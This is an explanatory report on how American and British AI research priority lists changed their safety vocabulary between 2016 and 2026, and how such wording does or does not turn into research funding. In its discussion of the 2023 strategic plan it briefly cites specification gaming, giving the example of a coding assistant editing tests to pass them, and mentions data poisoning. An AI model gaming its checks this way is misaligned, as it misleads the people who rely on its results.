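# How governments' AI priorities change their wording, and what that does to safety funding

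## How a government's AI priorities become research money

Governments that fund artificial intelligence (AI) research also publish priority lists, which are official documents, or parts of documents, that name the research topics they want pursued or funded. Most entries concern capability, such as better models, better chips and robots. A smaller group concerns preventing harm, and over the past decade officials have kept changing their words for it. They have called it responsible AI, trustworthy AI, assurance, robustness, safety, security, interpretability and control. Researchers who want grants and campaigners who want safer systems both watch these words because they assume money follows them. But a priority must pass through several offices before it reaches a laboratory, and most of those offices can change it or quietly drop it.

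### Kinds of priority list

National strategies are the broadest statements of a government's priorities and the least binding. American law requires the White House to write one on science and national security after each new National Security Strategy, but lets it choose the priorities. The latest, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), mostly uses the verb "should" and acknowledges that the money depends on Congress. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was no more binding. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, reports that the committee was still approving bills in June 2026 to write parts of that plan into law.

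Agencies must carry out an executive order as far as existing law allows, until the president or a successor revokes it. But a president cannot create new funding by order. In November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI across the sciences, and directed the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for it. The department's $150 million for preparing scientific data for AI came from an act that Congress had passed that July.

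The yearly research budget memo is more closely tied to funding, because one of the two officials who sign it runs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews every agency's budget. The other heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The memo for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), dated July 21, lists priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate". It uses "shall" only near the end, where it requires every agency with a research budget of $3 billion or more to submit an action plan within 90 days. Those plans cover funding practices such as longer grants and faster reviews. Research topics are still chosen through the ordinary budget process, where the memo only asks agencies to consider its priorities.

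Critical technology lists name the technologies that a government considers important to national security. They have kept the same form but now carry more force. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) warned that the list "should not be interpreted as a priority list for either policy development or funding". Two years later the White House attached an updated list to its strategy and told agencies that they "should include, within their R&D activities, a dedicated focus" on American leadership in the listed areas. This instruction is stronger, but it applies to whole areas, such as "artificial intelligence and autonomy". The entries under that area, including interpretability and control, only illustrate what it covers. An agency could therefore follow the instruction without funding any safety research, for example by spending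 its whole AI budget on drone swarms.

The last kind is an institute's remit, which states what a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is meant to do. A remit covers few people and modest sums, but it binds those people directly, because the managers who receive it decide what the staff will test next month. A minister can also rewrite it quickly.

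### The American chain

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, as the Congressional Budget Office explains. Fiscal 2028 therefore begins in October 2027. Agencies work on about three fiscal years at once. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 16 slide deck from the standards agency NIST, shows all three on one timeline: a 2026 spending plan under review, 2027 bills in Congress, and a 2028 request in preparation. The steps for a single year's money are as follows.

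1. The White House issues the budget memo. It usually does so in August, while agencies are drafting their requests, according to FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), a notice from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. The memo for fiscal 2027 came on September 23, 2025.
2. The agency submits its request. NIST sends its own to the Department of Commerce, which submits a request to OMB. Fiorentino and Riccard (2022), in *The Executive Budget Process*, put OMB's usual deadline in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year starts, so a memo of late September can hardly have shaped much of the drafting. OMB examiners then check each request against the president's policy and tell the agency what it may ask for, a stage that officials call passback. Agencies can appeal.
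3. The president sends the combined request to Congress. The law sets the first Monday in February as the deadline; the 2027 request came in April 2026. Congress may ignore any of it.
4. Congress appropriates. House and Senate committees mark up separate bills and then reconcile them. They are often late: the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* puts final action, in recent practice, somewhere between December and May. Until then agencies live on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that typically holds them to the previous year's amounts. A newly named priority has no previous year.
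5. The agency divides what it has received. OMB releases the money in portions, and the agency allocates it to programmes, with limited freedom to move sums between them later. Gates and Szakal listed NIST's 2026 spending plan as under executive review in June, and they had listed it the same way in March. By June more than two-thirds of the fiscal year had gone.
6. A programme office publishes a call for proposals, the text that tells researchers which topics qualify, who may apply and how large the awards will be. Most researchers first meet the official vocabulary here.
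7. The agency makes awards. Expert reviewers score the proposals, and since an executive order of August 2025 a senior political appointee must also review discretionary grants. Many applicants get nothing. Under the 2027 request, the House Science Committee reports, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, expects to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent.

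This process is slow by the standards of AI. A topic in the July 2026 memo can reach an appropriation for October 2027 at the earliest, and a first grant probably in 2028. By then, the White House will have issued at least one more memo. Priorities can also be dropped sooner. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) asked for work on the interpretability and controllability of AI systems. Their next memo, which they signed while Congress was still considering the 2027 request, has no such entry.

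### The British chain

Britain's process has fewer public steps. The Treasury holds a spending review, which fixes each department's budget for several years. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029–30. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then allocates its share, much of it to UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body over the research councils. The councils issue calls for proposals, reviewers score the proposals, and the awards follow. AISI, which is part of the department, awards grants in the same way but also spends directly on its own staff and computing, without a call.

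Parliament votes every year on the sums, which are set out in documents called Estimates, but a government with a majority gets what it asks for. There is therefore hardly any gap between what the executive wants and what the legislature grants, unlike in the United States. Funding plans instead change between the review and the allocation, when a department can protect one programme by cutting another with little publicity.

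The two countries also differ at the last step, when individual proposals are chosen. When British ministers fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, they must by law have regard to the Haldane principle, under which researchers rather than politicians judge individual proposals. The UK research councils also run open competitions in which applicants choose their own subject, as does NSF in many of its standing programmes. These competitions can fund a safety topic that no priority list mentions.

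### Why an announced sum is not yet spending

The request is the amount the executive asks for, and the enacted sum is the amount the legislature grants. Money is obligated once an agency has legally committed itself to spend it. According to the budget glossary of GAO (2005), the audit office of Congress, an agency does this when it signs a contract or awards a grant. The actual payments, called outlays, may come years later.

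NIST's budget for fiscal 2026 shows how much a president's request and the enacted budget can differ. The president requested $831.9 million and Congress enacted $1,847.1 million, according to the *NIST Budget Update* of March 27 (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Of the enacted sum, $663.2 million went to projects that members of Congress had picked themselves, many of them buildings. The difference was much smaller for NIST's own laboratory research, for which the president requested $707.2 million and Congress enacted $843.9 million. That was an increase over the request but a cut from the previous year's $857.2 million.

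A fourth figure, the authorized amount, also often appears in headlines. An authorization allows Congress to appropriate up to that amount later, but it provides no money itself. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, while the president requested $4.0 billion. The last enacted figure, for 2026, was $8.75 billion.

Money that Congress has appropriated can still go unspent. Funds lapse if an agency does not obligate them within a set period, usually one year or several. Before then, Congress can cancel them through a rescission, and the president can propose one or withhold the funds for a time. So when a government announces money for AI safety, the sum may be a request, an authorization, a multi-year total or a signed grant, and only a signed grant commits an agency to pay a researcher.

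### How a description picks the office

The wording of a priority matters partly because it determines who handles it. A frame is a way of describing a problem that determines what counts as harm, who is responsible and which remedies look natural. For example, if a user asks a chatbot about household chemicals and gets working instructions for making a toxic gas, all three depend on how the problem is framed.

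An official concerned with fairness will ask who bears the risk. The chatbot's filters may catch a dangerous answer in English but miss it in Urdu, which makes the product more dangerous for Urdu speakers. That complaint belongs with a civil rights or consumer protection office, and the obvious remedy is to make the filters work equally well in every language. An official concerned with safety will see a product that fails to behave as its maker intended. That is a matter for a standards body or product regulator, which would want tests before release. An official concerned with security will worry that the person asking may be planning an attack, and the case will go to a body with links to the intelligence agencies. In the United States that could well be CAISI, since Gates and Szakal include chemical and biological threats in the testing that its requested funding increase would pay for.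 The remedies also shift towards restricted access and unpublished test results.

The chatbot and its answer are the same each time, but different budgets pay for the work and different kinds of researchers see the funding call.

### Terms, and what counts as safety funding

Officials do not use the terms below consistently, and several overlap. These are the working meanings.

| Term | Meaning |
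|---|---|
| Responsible AI | AI that people develop and use according to stated social and ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and accountability |
| Trustworthy AI | AI that has a listed set of properties (valid, safe, secure, explainable, fair and others) which together should justify trust |
| Assurance | Measuring, evaluating and communicating evidence that a system meets stated requirements |
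| Robustness | Keeping intended performance under changed conditions; adversarial robustness means keeping it under deliberate attack |
| Interpretability | Making the behaviour and inner workings of an AI system understandable to people |
| Control | In policy documents, keeping AI systems within human intent and open to correction; some researchers use the word more narrowly |
| AI safety | Preventing serious harm from AI, whether from accident, misuse or systems that pursue unintended goals |
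| AI security | Protecting AI systems from attackers and society from hostile uses of AI; some governments add loss of control |

Safety funding means public money for research or testing meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whatever the programme is called. A grant to study the inner workings of language models in order to catch dangerous behaviour counts even if the funding call never mentions safety, but money for using AI to discover new materials doesn't, even if the word "trustworthy" appears often in the call.

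Many cases only partly fit the definition. The House Science Committee says the president's requested increase for CAISI consists of $11 million for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of AI systems, and $5 million for publishing evaluations of leading models and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Most of the $11 million fits the definition. Only part of the $5 million does, and the published figures don't break that amount down. Any total for safety funding therefore depends on judgement calls and should be given as a range.

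### The claim behind the interest in wording

People who lobby over a line in a strategy are relying on a causal claim with three steps:

1. Priority lists shape calls for proposals.
2. Calls shape what researchers do.
3. The named topics gain money that they would not otherwise have had.

Each step can fail while the others hold. An agency can satisfy a list by funding a different topic under the same heading. Researchers can answer a new call for proposals by relabelling, which means describing the same research in the new official vocabulary. The third step is the hardest to establish. Spending on a named topic may rise only because all AI spending is rising, or because an agency has moved money from another safety topic with an older name. To test this step, one would have to track the money obligated to the named topics and compare it with the money obligated to similar topics that the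 list left out.

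## How the wording of United States priority lists changed, 2016 to 2026

In February 2024, the AI entry in the official American list of technologies important to national security had five safety-related terms: assurance, safety, trust, security and responsible use. The August 2026 entry has interpretability, control, adversarial robustness and security, so only "security" is in both. The wording changed partly because a new president took office in between and the new administration dropped its predecessor's terms. But both administrations also changed their own wording while in office, and plans from three presidents included a research strategy on the safety and security of AI.

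### Strategic plans

In June 2016 a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies, ordered a plan for federal AI research. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came out that October with seven strategies. The first Trump administration's update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), added an eighth, on partnerships with industry, universities and allies. The Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) added a ninth, on international collaboration. Strategy 4, one of the original seven, had the heading "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems" in the 2023 update.

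This strategy may have lasted partly because it didn't require anyone to do anything specific. Michael Kratsios, who now co-signs the budget memos, wrote the covering letter for the 2019 plan when he was a deputy assistant to the president. He wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments". It set an expectation for the government's AI research as a whole.

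One of the two parts of Strategy 4 in the 2023 plan is about building safe AI. It includes specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task. For example, a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests might edit the tests. The council wrote that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

The part on security deals mostly with attackers, who may poison training data, alter an image in ways no person would notice, or tamper with the few software tools that most AI developers share. But the council also listed "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" as an open question in AI security. Such metrics would measure whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended, which most researchers would call a safety problem.

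The plan uses other terms elsewhere. In the heading of the first strategy, the council asked for "fundamental and responsible" AI research. The third strategy covers fairness, accountability, privacy, bias and explainability. In the sixth, on measurement, the council listed many properties of trustworthy AI, including interpretability, and asked for benchmarks and standards to assure all of them. An agency could have cited this plan whether it funded only fairness research or only defences against hackers.

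### Critical technology lists

The first technology list was an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). It has 20 entries in alphabetical order, including "Artificial Intelligence", which has no subtopics. Because the list includes no AI research topics, the absence of safety is not evidence of what the first Trump administration thought about it.

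In February 2022 the National Science and Technology Council divided each area into subfields. AI got seven, the last of which was "Safe and/or secure AI". The list did not include assurance, trust or responsible use. The council did explain why it left out responsible development. It wanted the list to focus on core technologies, so it excluded objectives that cut across all of them, though it called those objectives critical.

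The next list had no such explanation, but one of its entries now mentioned responsible use. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2024) released the list on February 12, 2024, with ten subfields under AI, including "AI assurance and assessment techniques" and "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". Experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices had chosen the subfields, and the National Science and Technology Council described the result as an interagency consensus. Eighteen bodies had also agreed on the much shorter wording of 2022.

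The August 2026 update is Appendix A of the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). It merges AI with autonomous systems, which were a separate area in the earlier lists, and gives the combined area 12 subfields. Two new entries, "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security", replace the two safety entries of 2024. A third new entry, "Autonomous agent identification and authentication", may also matter for safety, because people have to identify a misbehaving AI agent before they can stop it.

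The terms assurance, safety, trust and responsible use are gone from the 2026 AI entry. All four were in the 2024 entry, but only safety was in the 2022 entry, so the other three lasted for a single edition. "Assurance" still appears in the 2026 list under cybersecurity, where it refers to the computing supply chain.

The change partly reflects the lists' different purposes. The council offered the 2024 list as a resource for several purposes, including cooperation with allies and the use of technology in line with democratic values. The 2026 list belongs to a strategy about military capability and homeland defence. The threshold for inclusion also rose. The 2024 list covered technologies "potentially significant" to national security, while the 2026 list covers those that "are or may become critically important". Responsible use is harder to justify on those terms, while interpretability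 and control are easy to justify because a drone is of little use to a commander if nobody can explain or correct its decisions.

Although the word "safety" disappeared, the White House warned in the body of the same strategy that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It ruled out halting progress and proposed that the United States lead in the technology, so that a breakthrough elsewhere would not catch the country by surprise. A search only for "AI safety" would miss this passage, although it concerns some of the largest risks that safety researchers study.

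The White House also promised that its science office and the National Security Council would coordinate more detailed strategies or plans for the technologies in the appendix. Until those exist, the two new safety entries, eight words in total, have no explanation.

### Budget memos

The words "interpretability" and "control" appeared together in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, before they appeared in the 2026 list. The White House memo for fiscal 2027 followed two months after the plan. Its paragraph on AI lists four areas of emphasis for fundamental research. The first two, better architectures and techniques that need less data, are about capability. The third is "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", where steerability is how readily people can direct a system's behaviour. The fourth is adversarial robustness, resilience and security.

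Later in the paragraph, the memo calls for better methods of AI evaluation and measurement, with reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples. The terms "safety", "trustworthiness", "responsible use" and "assurance" don't appear in the paragraph. Even so, the text was fairly generous to safety researchers, because half of the fundamental topics were in their field and the evaluation work covered much of what assurance means.

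The memo for fiscal 2028, which Kratsios and Vought signed on July 21, 2026, mentions no research on the interpretability, controllability or steerability of AI systems, on their adversarial robustness, or on AI safety or security under any other name. The closest it comes is a request for robots capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments".

The 2026 memo dropped the old list's two capability topics, architectures and data-efficient techniques, along with its safety topics, so safety was not singled out for removal. In the 2025 memo AI was something agencies should study and improve, while in the 2026 memo it is mainly a tool for other sciences. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to build AI models of natural phenomena, prepare scientific data for training, and connect AI to laboratory equipment. They wanted facilities where AI systems would generate hypotheses, run experiments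 and interpret the results in real time. They did not ask for research on how to keep such a system under control, though it would obviously complement that work.

Kratsios and Vought did give a general reason for this emphasis. They told agencies to prioritise AI work that industry was unlikely to pursue, and they described the Genesis Mission as a way to avoid crowding fields where private capital is already abundant. Safety research could be judged either way. A programme manager could argue that companies underinvest in it, because a method that makes every model easier to inspect helps competitors as much as its inventor. A budget examiner could answer that the leading companies already employ interpretability researchers. The manager might also try to fit the work under mathematics and computer science, where the memo's listed subjects include statistics and uncertainty quantification.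 The manager would not have needed these arguments in fiscal 2027, when the memo named the research explicitly.

The August 2026 strategy, which came out within weeks of the memo, does include interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The White House described the two documents as consistent and gave them different roles. The memo sets research budget priorities for fiscal 2028, while the strategy guides how research for national security is organised. An agency with a defence or intelligence mission can therefore cite the strategy when it asks for interpretability money. The National Science Foundation, which has a broader mission, can cite it too, but its case is weaker because the memo, which governs its budget request, has no entry for interpretability.

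### The terms side by side

The table tracks eight terms: responsible, trustworthy (or trust), assurance, robustness, safety, security, interpretability and control. It covers the AI entries in the technology lists and memos. It covers only the headings of the 2023 strategic plan, because the text beneath them contains nearly every term, and only the strategy on safety and security in the two earlier plans.

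| Document | Date | Administration | Terms present | Terms absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | October 2016 | Obama | Safety, security | Not compared |
| Strategic plan | June 2019 | Trump (first) | Safety, security | Not compared |
| Technology list | October 2020 | Trump (first) | None; AI has no subfields | All eight |
| Technology list | February 2022 | Biden | Safety, security | Responsible, trustworthy, assurance, robustness, interpretability, control |
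| Strategic plan | May 2023 | Biden | Responsible, trustworthy, safety, security | Assurance, robustness, interpretability, control |
| Technology list | February 2024 | Biden | Responsible, trust, assurance, safety, security | Robustness, interpretability, control |
| Budget memo, fiscal 2027 | September 2025 | Trump (second) | Robustness, security, interpretability, controllability; also steerability and resilience | Responsible, trustworthy, assurance, safety |
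| Budget memo, fiscal 2028 | July 2026 | Trump (second) | None | All eight |
| Technology list | August 2026 | Trump (second) | Robustness, security, interpretability, control | Responsible, trustworthy, assurance, safety |

Two rows contain no safety terms. Both belong to Trump administrations, but the reasons differ. The 2020 list was too short to include any AI topic, while the 14-page fiscal 2028 memo discusses AI at length without using any safety terms.

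When the second Trump administration used safety-related terms, it used the same group both times and left out the same four, so the choice is unlikely to have been a drafting accident. It also fits with the June 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, which removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

### Removed, added and redefined

The AI entry included "responsible use" in 2024 but not in 2026. The 2026 entry still covers privacy, one of the usual principles of responsible AI, through "Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning". No term in the list now covers fairness or accountability. A researcher who studies whether a hiring algorithm treats applicants equally could have pointed to the 2024 entry, but would struggle to find a relevant term in the 2026 one.

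The term "interpretability" was added, at least to the technology lists, though the government had used it before. The 2023 strategic plan included it among many properties that a trustworthy system should have, such as transparency and resilience. By 2025 it was a research topic in its own right, and officials had paired it with control. This change could affect what agencies fund. Under the older wording, an agency could support tools that explain to applicants why they were refused a loan. The newer wording points more towards studying what happens inside a model so that its operators can correct it.

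The word "security" stayed in the lists throughout, but its meaning seems to have changed. The 2022 phrase "Safe and/or secure AI" did not make clear whether safety and security were one subject or two. In 2023 the security part of the strategic plan included goal alignment. By 2026 "security" is paired only with adversarial robustness, which suggests a narrower concern with people who attack AI systems, and alignment would now have to go under "control" if it belongs anywhere. None of the lists defines "security", so this reading is inferred from the words around it. Officials could still read "AI security" broadly enough to include hostile uses of AI, such as help with a cyberattack.

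### Limits of comparing words

A simple search for these words gives misleading results. The fiscal 2028 memo uses "control" several times, but only for the control of light, quantum systems and spacecraft, and for AI's control of laboratory experiments. The 2026 technology list has "Autonomous command and control", a military function, a few lines above "Interpretability and control". In the fiscal 2027 memo, "trusted" comes before "autonomy" in the passages on missile defence and military space systems. Counting that as trustworthy AI would suggest continuity with the Biden years when there is hardly any.

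Searches also miss topics that officials describe in other words. For example, the fiscal 2027 memo includes evaluation methods that amount to assurance, but it does not call them that. A topic can also be left out because of a list's format, as happened with responsible development in the 2022 list.

In 2023 the council called for precise, agreed definitions of terms such as transparency, explainability and interpretability. The two technology lists published since then don't define any of their safety terms, so two agencies can follow the same entry and fund quite different research.

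The council suggested that agencies might consult the 2022 and 2024 technology lists when competing for foreign talent or protecting sensitive technology from theft. Listing a technology could therefore lead to tighter laboratory security without any new research.

None of these documents records what agencies spent. The technology list in effect in 2024 did not include the word "interpretability", but a university team studying the inner workings of language models that year may still have had federal money. By 2026 the word was in Appendix A, though only award records can show whether a team doing this work has a grant.

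## Responsible and trustworthy AI

Officials often use "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" interchangeably, but responsible AI is about how people behave when they build or use a system, while trustworthy AI is about the system's properties. Both terms spread through American research programmes until early 2025, when the second Trump administration began to remove them. NIST still used "trustworthy" in some of its work in 2026.

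### Where the definitions come from

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The United States, then under the first Trump administration, was among the members that endorsed it. The standard, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", a phrase that makes people the stewards of AI. It defines five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors", but not "responsible" or "trustworthy", so readers have to infer their meaning from the five principles that follow.

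1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Everyone with a stake in AI should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality.
2. **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law and human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination.
3. **Transparency and explainability.** AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone a decision has harmed enough information to challenge it.
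4. **Robustness, security and safety.** AI systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without posing unreasonable safety risks. AI actors should keep records and manage risks throughout a system's life.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

All but the fourth of the five OECD AI Principles begin with what people should do, rather than with the AI system. The principles use the term "AI actors" to include organisations that deploy or operate AI, so both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the company that made it have duties.

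The members also recommended that governments consider long-term public investment in research on trustworthy AI, covering technical problems and social, legal and ethical questions. A science ministry could copy the phrase "trustworthy AI" into its own priority list. The European Union adopted the phrase in the same year.

The main American definitions come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress ordered it in 2020, and NIST released it in January 2023. It sorts these organisations' work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The executive summary describes responsible AI as a set of practices that help an organisation keep its decisions about a system in line with its aims and values, with human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as the core concepts. NIST also borrows an international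 standards body's idea of "professional responsibility", meaning that the people who make AI recognise their influence over others.

For trustworthy AI, NIST listed seven characteristics of a system, which make it easier to test a particular product against the term.

### A hiring model that is accurate, secure and unfair

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The model accurately predicts which applicants past managers would have rated highly, and no attacker has stolen its data or tricked it. But it ranks applicants over fifty near the bottom even when they are as qualified as younger ones. Reuters reported a similar case in 2018, in which Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its staff found that it marked down applications from women.

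The middle column of the table condenses the definitions in the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023). The last column applies them to the hospital's model.

| Characteristic | What it requires | The hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence that the system does its intended job, consistently and in varied conditions | Passes if past ratings are a fair test of a good nurse; otherwise doubtful |
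| Safe | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Probably passes |
| Secure and resilient | Protection against attack, and recovery from unexpected events | Passes |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for the results | Depends on what the hospital tells applicants |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | Could pass, even if the explanation is that age counted against someone |
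| Privacy-enhanced | Protection of people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting the data collected | Could pass |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Action against harmful bias and discrimination | Fails |

NIST called "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable and described trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. By that standard the model isn't trustworthy, however accurate it is and even if nobody meant to discriminate. NIST recognised that bias can arise without prejudice or intent, and the managers' old ratings could have introduced such bias into the model.

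But the framework gives the hospital some room to disagree. NIST acknowledged that the characteristics involve trade-offs and that all seven rarely apply in every setting, and it left the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. A hospital could decide that a wide age gap was tolerable and still claim to have followed the framework. NIST could not overrule that decision, although a court applying discrimination law could. Closing the gap wouldn't necessarily make the system fair either. NIST gave the example of a system whose predictions are balanced across groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

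The hospital may have acted responsibly even though its system is untrustworthy. Most people would call its conduct fairly responsible if staff had tested the model for gaps by sex and race, published the results and given rejected applicants a way to appeal, but never thought of testing for age. If the hospital learned about the age gap and kept using the model, its conduct would be irresponsible too, since the OECD's second principle requires AI actors to respect non-discrimination. A trustworthy system can also be used irresponsibly, for example if a manager uses a fair hiring model to choose whom to dismiss, a purpose for which nobody tested it.

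Accountability is hard to place under either "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. NIST listed it among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, but only people and organisations can be held to account. NIST partly conceded this when it wrote that accountability and transparency also concern a system's external setting.

The distinction affects which researchers a funder attracts. A call for trustworthy AI suits computer scientists who would measure the age gap and retrain the model, while a call for responsible AI also suits lawyers and sociologists who would study why the hospital bought the model and who checked it. Both groups could have cited the framework, and hiring was an obvious subject for them. A NIST slide presentation gave hiring as an example of a setting for which an organisation might write its own version of the guidance.

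### Programmes that carried the terms

The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran several programmes under these words. In 2019 it started Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon, each committing up to $10 million over three years. Amazon had a conflict of interest, because it sells AI and was helping to pay for research into AI's faults. To limit this, NSF chose the winning proposals without Amazon. The three-year commitment ended well before the second Trump administration took office, so in 2025 there was no open programme to cancel, only any individual grants still running.

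In May 2023, NSF and NIST gave $20 million over five years to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland leads the institute, with partners that include George Washington University and Morgan State University. Its researchers study how people affected by AI can help design and govern it, a subject closer to "responsible AI" than the word "trustworthy" in the institute's name suggests.

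NSF opened its Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) programme in January 2024. NSF and five philanthropic organisations put about $16 million into the first competition. AI was only one of the eligible technologies, so the whole sum can't be counted as AI funding. The programme lasts only as long as NSF keeps issuing calls for proposals, and the White House has stopped asking for responsible AI in its budget memos.

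The British counterpart is Responsible AI UK, which UK Research and Innovation set up in 2023 with £31 million. The University of Southampton leads it. The programme awards its own grants, and in 2024 it put £12 million into three large projects on AI in health and social care, law enforcement and financial services.

The three American sums add up to $56 million, of which up to $10 million came from Amazon. The total is small compared with what NIST alone gets for laboratory research in a single year. How much counts as safety funding depends on which harms are considered serious. Someone who considers wrongly losing a job or a loan serious would include most of the fairness research, while someone concerned mainly with mass casualties would include almost none of it.

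### New instructions for NIST's partners

NIST began recruiting in November 2023 for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research partnership that grew to more than 280 organisations. Members sign a cooperative research agreement to contribute expertise, data, models or facilities. By law a federal laboratory can't pay its partners under such an agreement, so the agreement's wording affects what members work on together but not who gets a grant. NIST (2023) stated the aim as "safe and trustworthy AI" and asked for members with expertise in fields such as responsible AI, human-AI teaming, and socio-technical methods, which deal with how people and institutions interact with technology.

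In early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised agreement, according to *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. In it, NIST reportedly told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the previous version, NIST had encouraged them to find and address discriminatory behaviour in models related, for instance, to gender, race, age or economic inequality.

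The article cites no document or named official for this account, so the exact wording is uncertain, but there is other evidence of a change. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the president's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. By March 2026, NIST had also dropped the words "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" from its web description of the consortium's aims, and said that it would prioritise research to "promote the development and use of AI".

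On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that it had shortened the group's name to the NIST AI Consortium. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. One of the consortium's six task groups has "Bias Effects" in its name and works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The task group is a partnership with IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. Bias and misinformation therefore remained acceptable research subjects at NIST, at least where they could mislead intelligence analysts, though the task group's description doesn't cover job applicants.

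By October 2026 NIST had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in most of its invitation to new members. It sought expertise in fields including security vulnerabilities, governance, psychometrics and "Super Intelligence Explainability and Interpretability", but no longer listed responsible AI, human-AI teaming or socio-technical methods. A researcher who audits hiring software might still get in under governance or testing, but would have to present that software as a step towards superintelligence.

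### The order to revise the framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its risk framework, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House did not tell NIST to delete "responsible", "trustworthy" or "fair".

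Read literally, the order would barely change NIST's definitions. Neither misinformation nor climate change appears in the framework's 2023 executive summary or in its chapter on trustworthiness, and "diversity" appears in those sections only where NIST recommends seeking a wider range of opinions. Read more broadly, the order would require NIST to rewrite or delete the seventh characteristic, fairness, because NIST defined it in terms of "equality and equity". If NIST deleted it, the hospital's hiring model would no longer fail any of the characteristics, unless NIST covered the problem under validity.

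The OECD had moved the other way a year earlier. When its members revised their recommendation in May 2024, they kept fairness in the principles and added misinformation and environmental sustainability. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. This is close to what American officials now call control, so the recommendation shows that a government can ask for control of AI systems without giving up fairness.

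Companies that use the framework were wary of a rewrite. In February 2026, ten industry groups, whose members include banks, carmakers and technology companies, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to defend it, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). They called it "the ideal vehicle" for carrying out the administration's priorities, including faster innovation and fewer regulatory barriers. Lobbyists told Axios that businesses had spent time and money on the guidance and feared losing the parts that officials considered "woke". They also worried that a broad rewrite might prompt states to issue their own versions.

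The lobbyists expected a revised version soon, but by August NIST still said the revision was in progress. The 2023 text, including the fairness characteristic, remained available. NIST had also published a concept note in April 2026 for new guidance on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". The word "trustworthy" has therefore lasted longer in NIST's advice to companies than in the White House's instructions to research agencies.

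### The grant terminations of 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF announced that it would end awards that no longer matched its priorities, such as those on diversity, equity and inclusion or misinformation. By early summer it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants, with the heaviest losses in education research. Signed grants were less secure than many researchers had assumed, because federal rules allow an agency to end an award that no longer serves its priorities if the award's terms provide for it.

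No official count separates out the AI projects, and unofficial counts depend on how the person counting classifies them. A study of racial bias in face recognition is clearly a responsible-AI project, but a scheme to bring more women into computer science courses is not, even if the courses teach machine learning. The total number of terminations is therefore a poor measure of how much research on fairness in AI ended.

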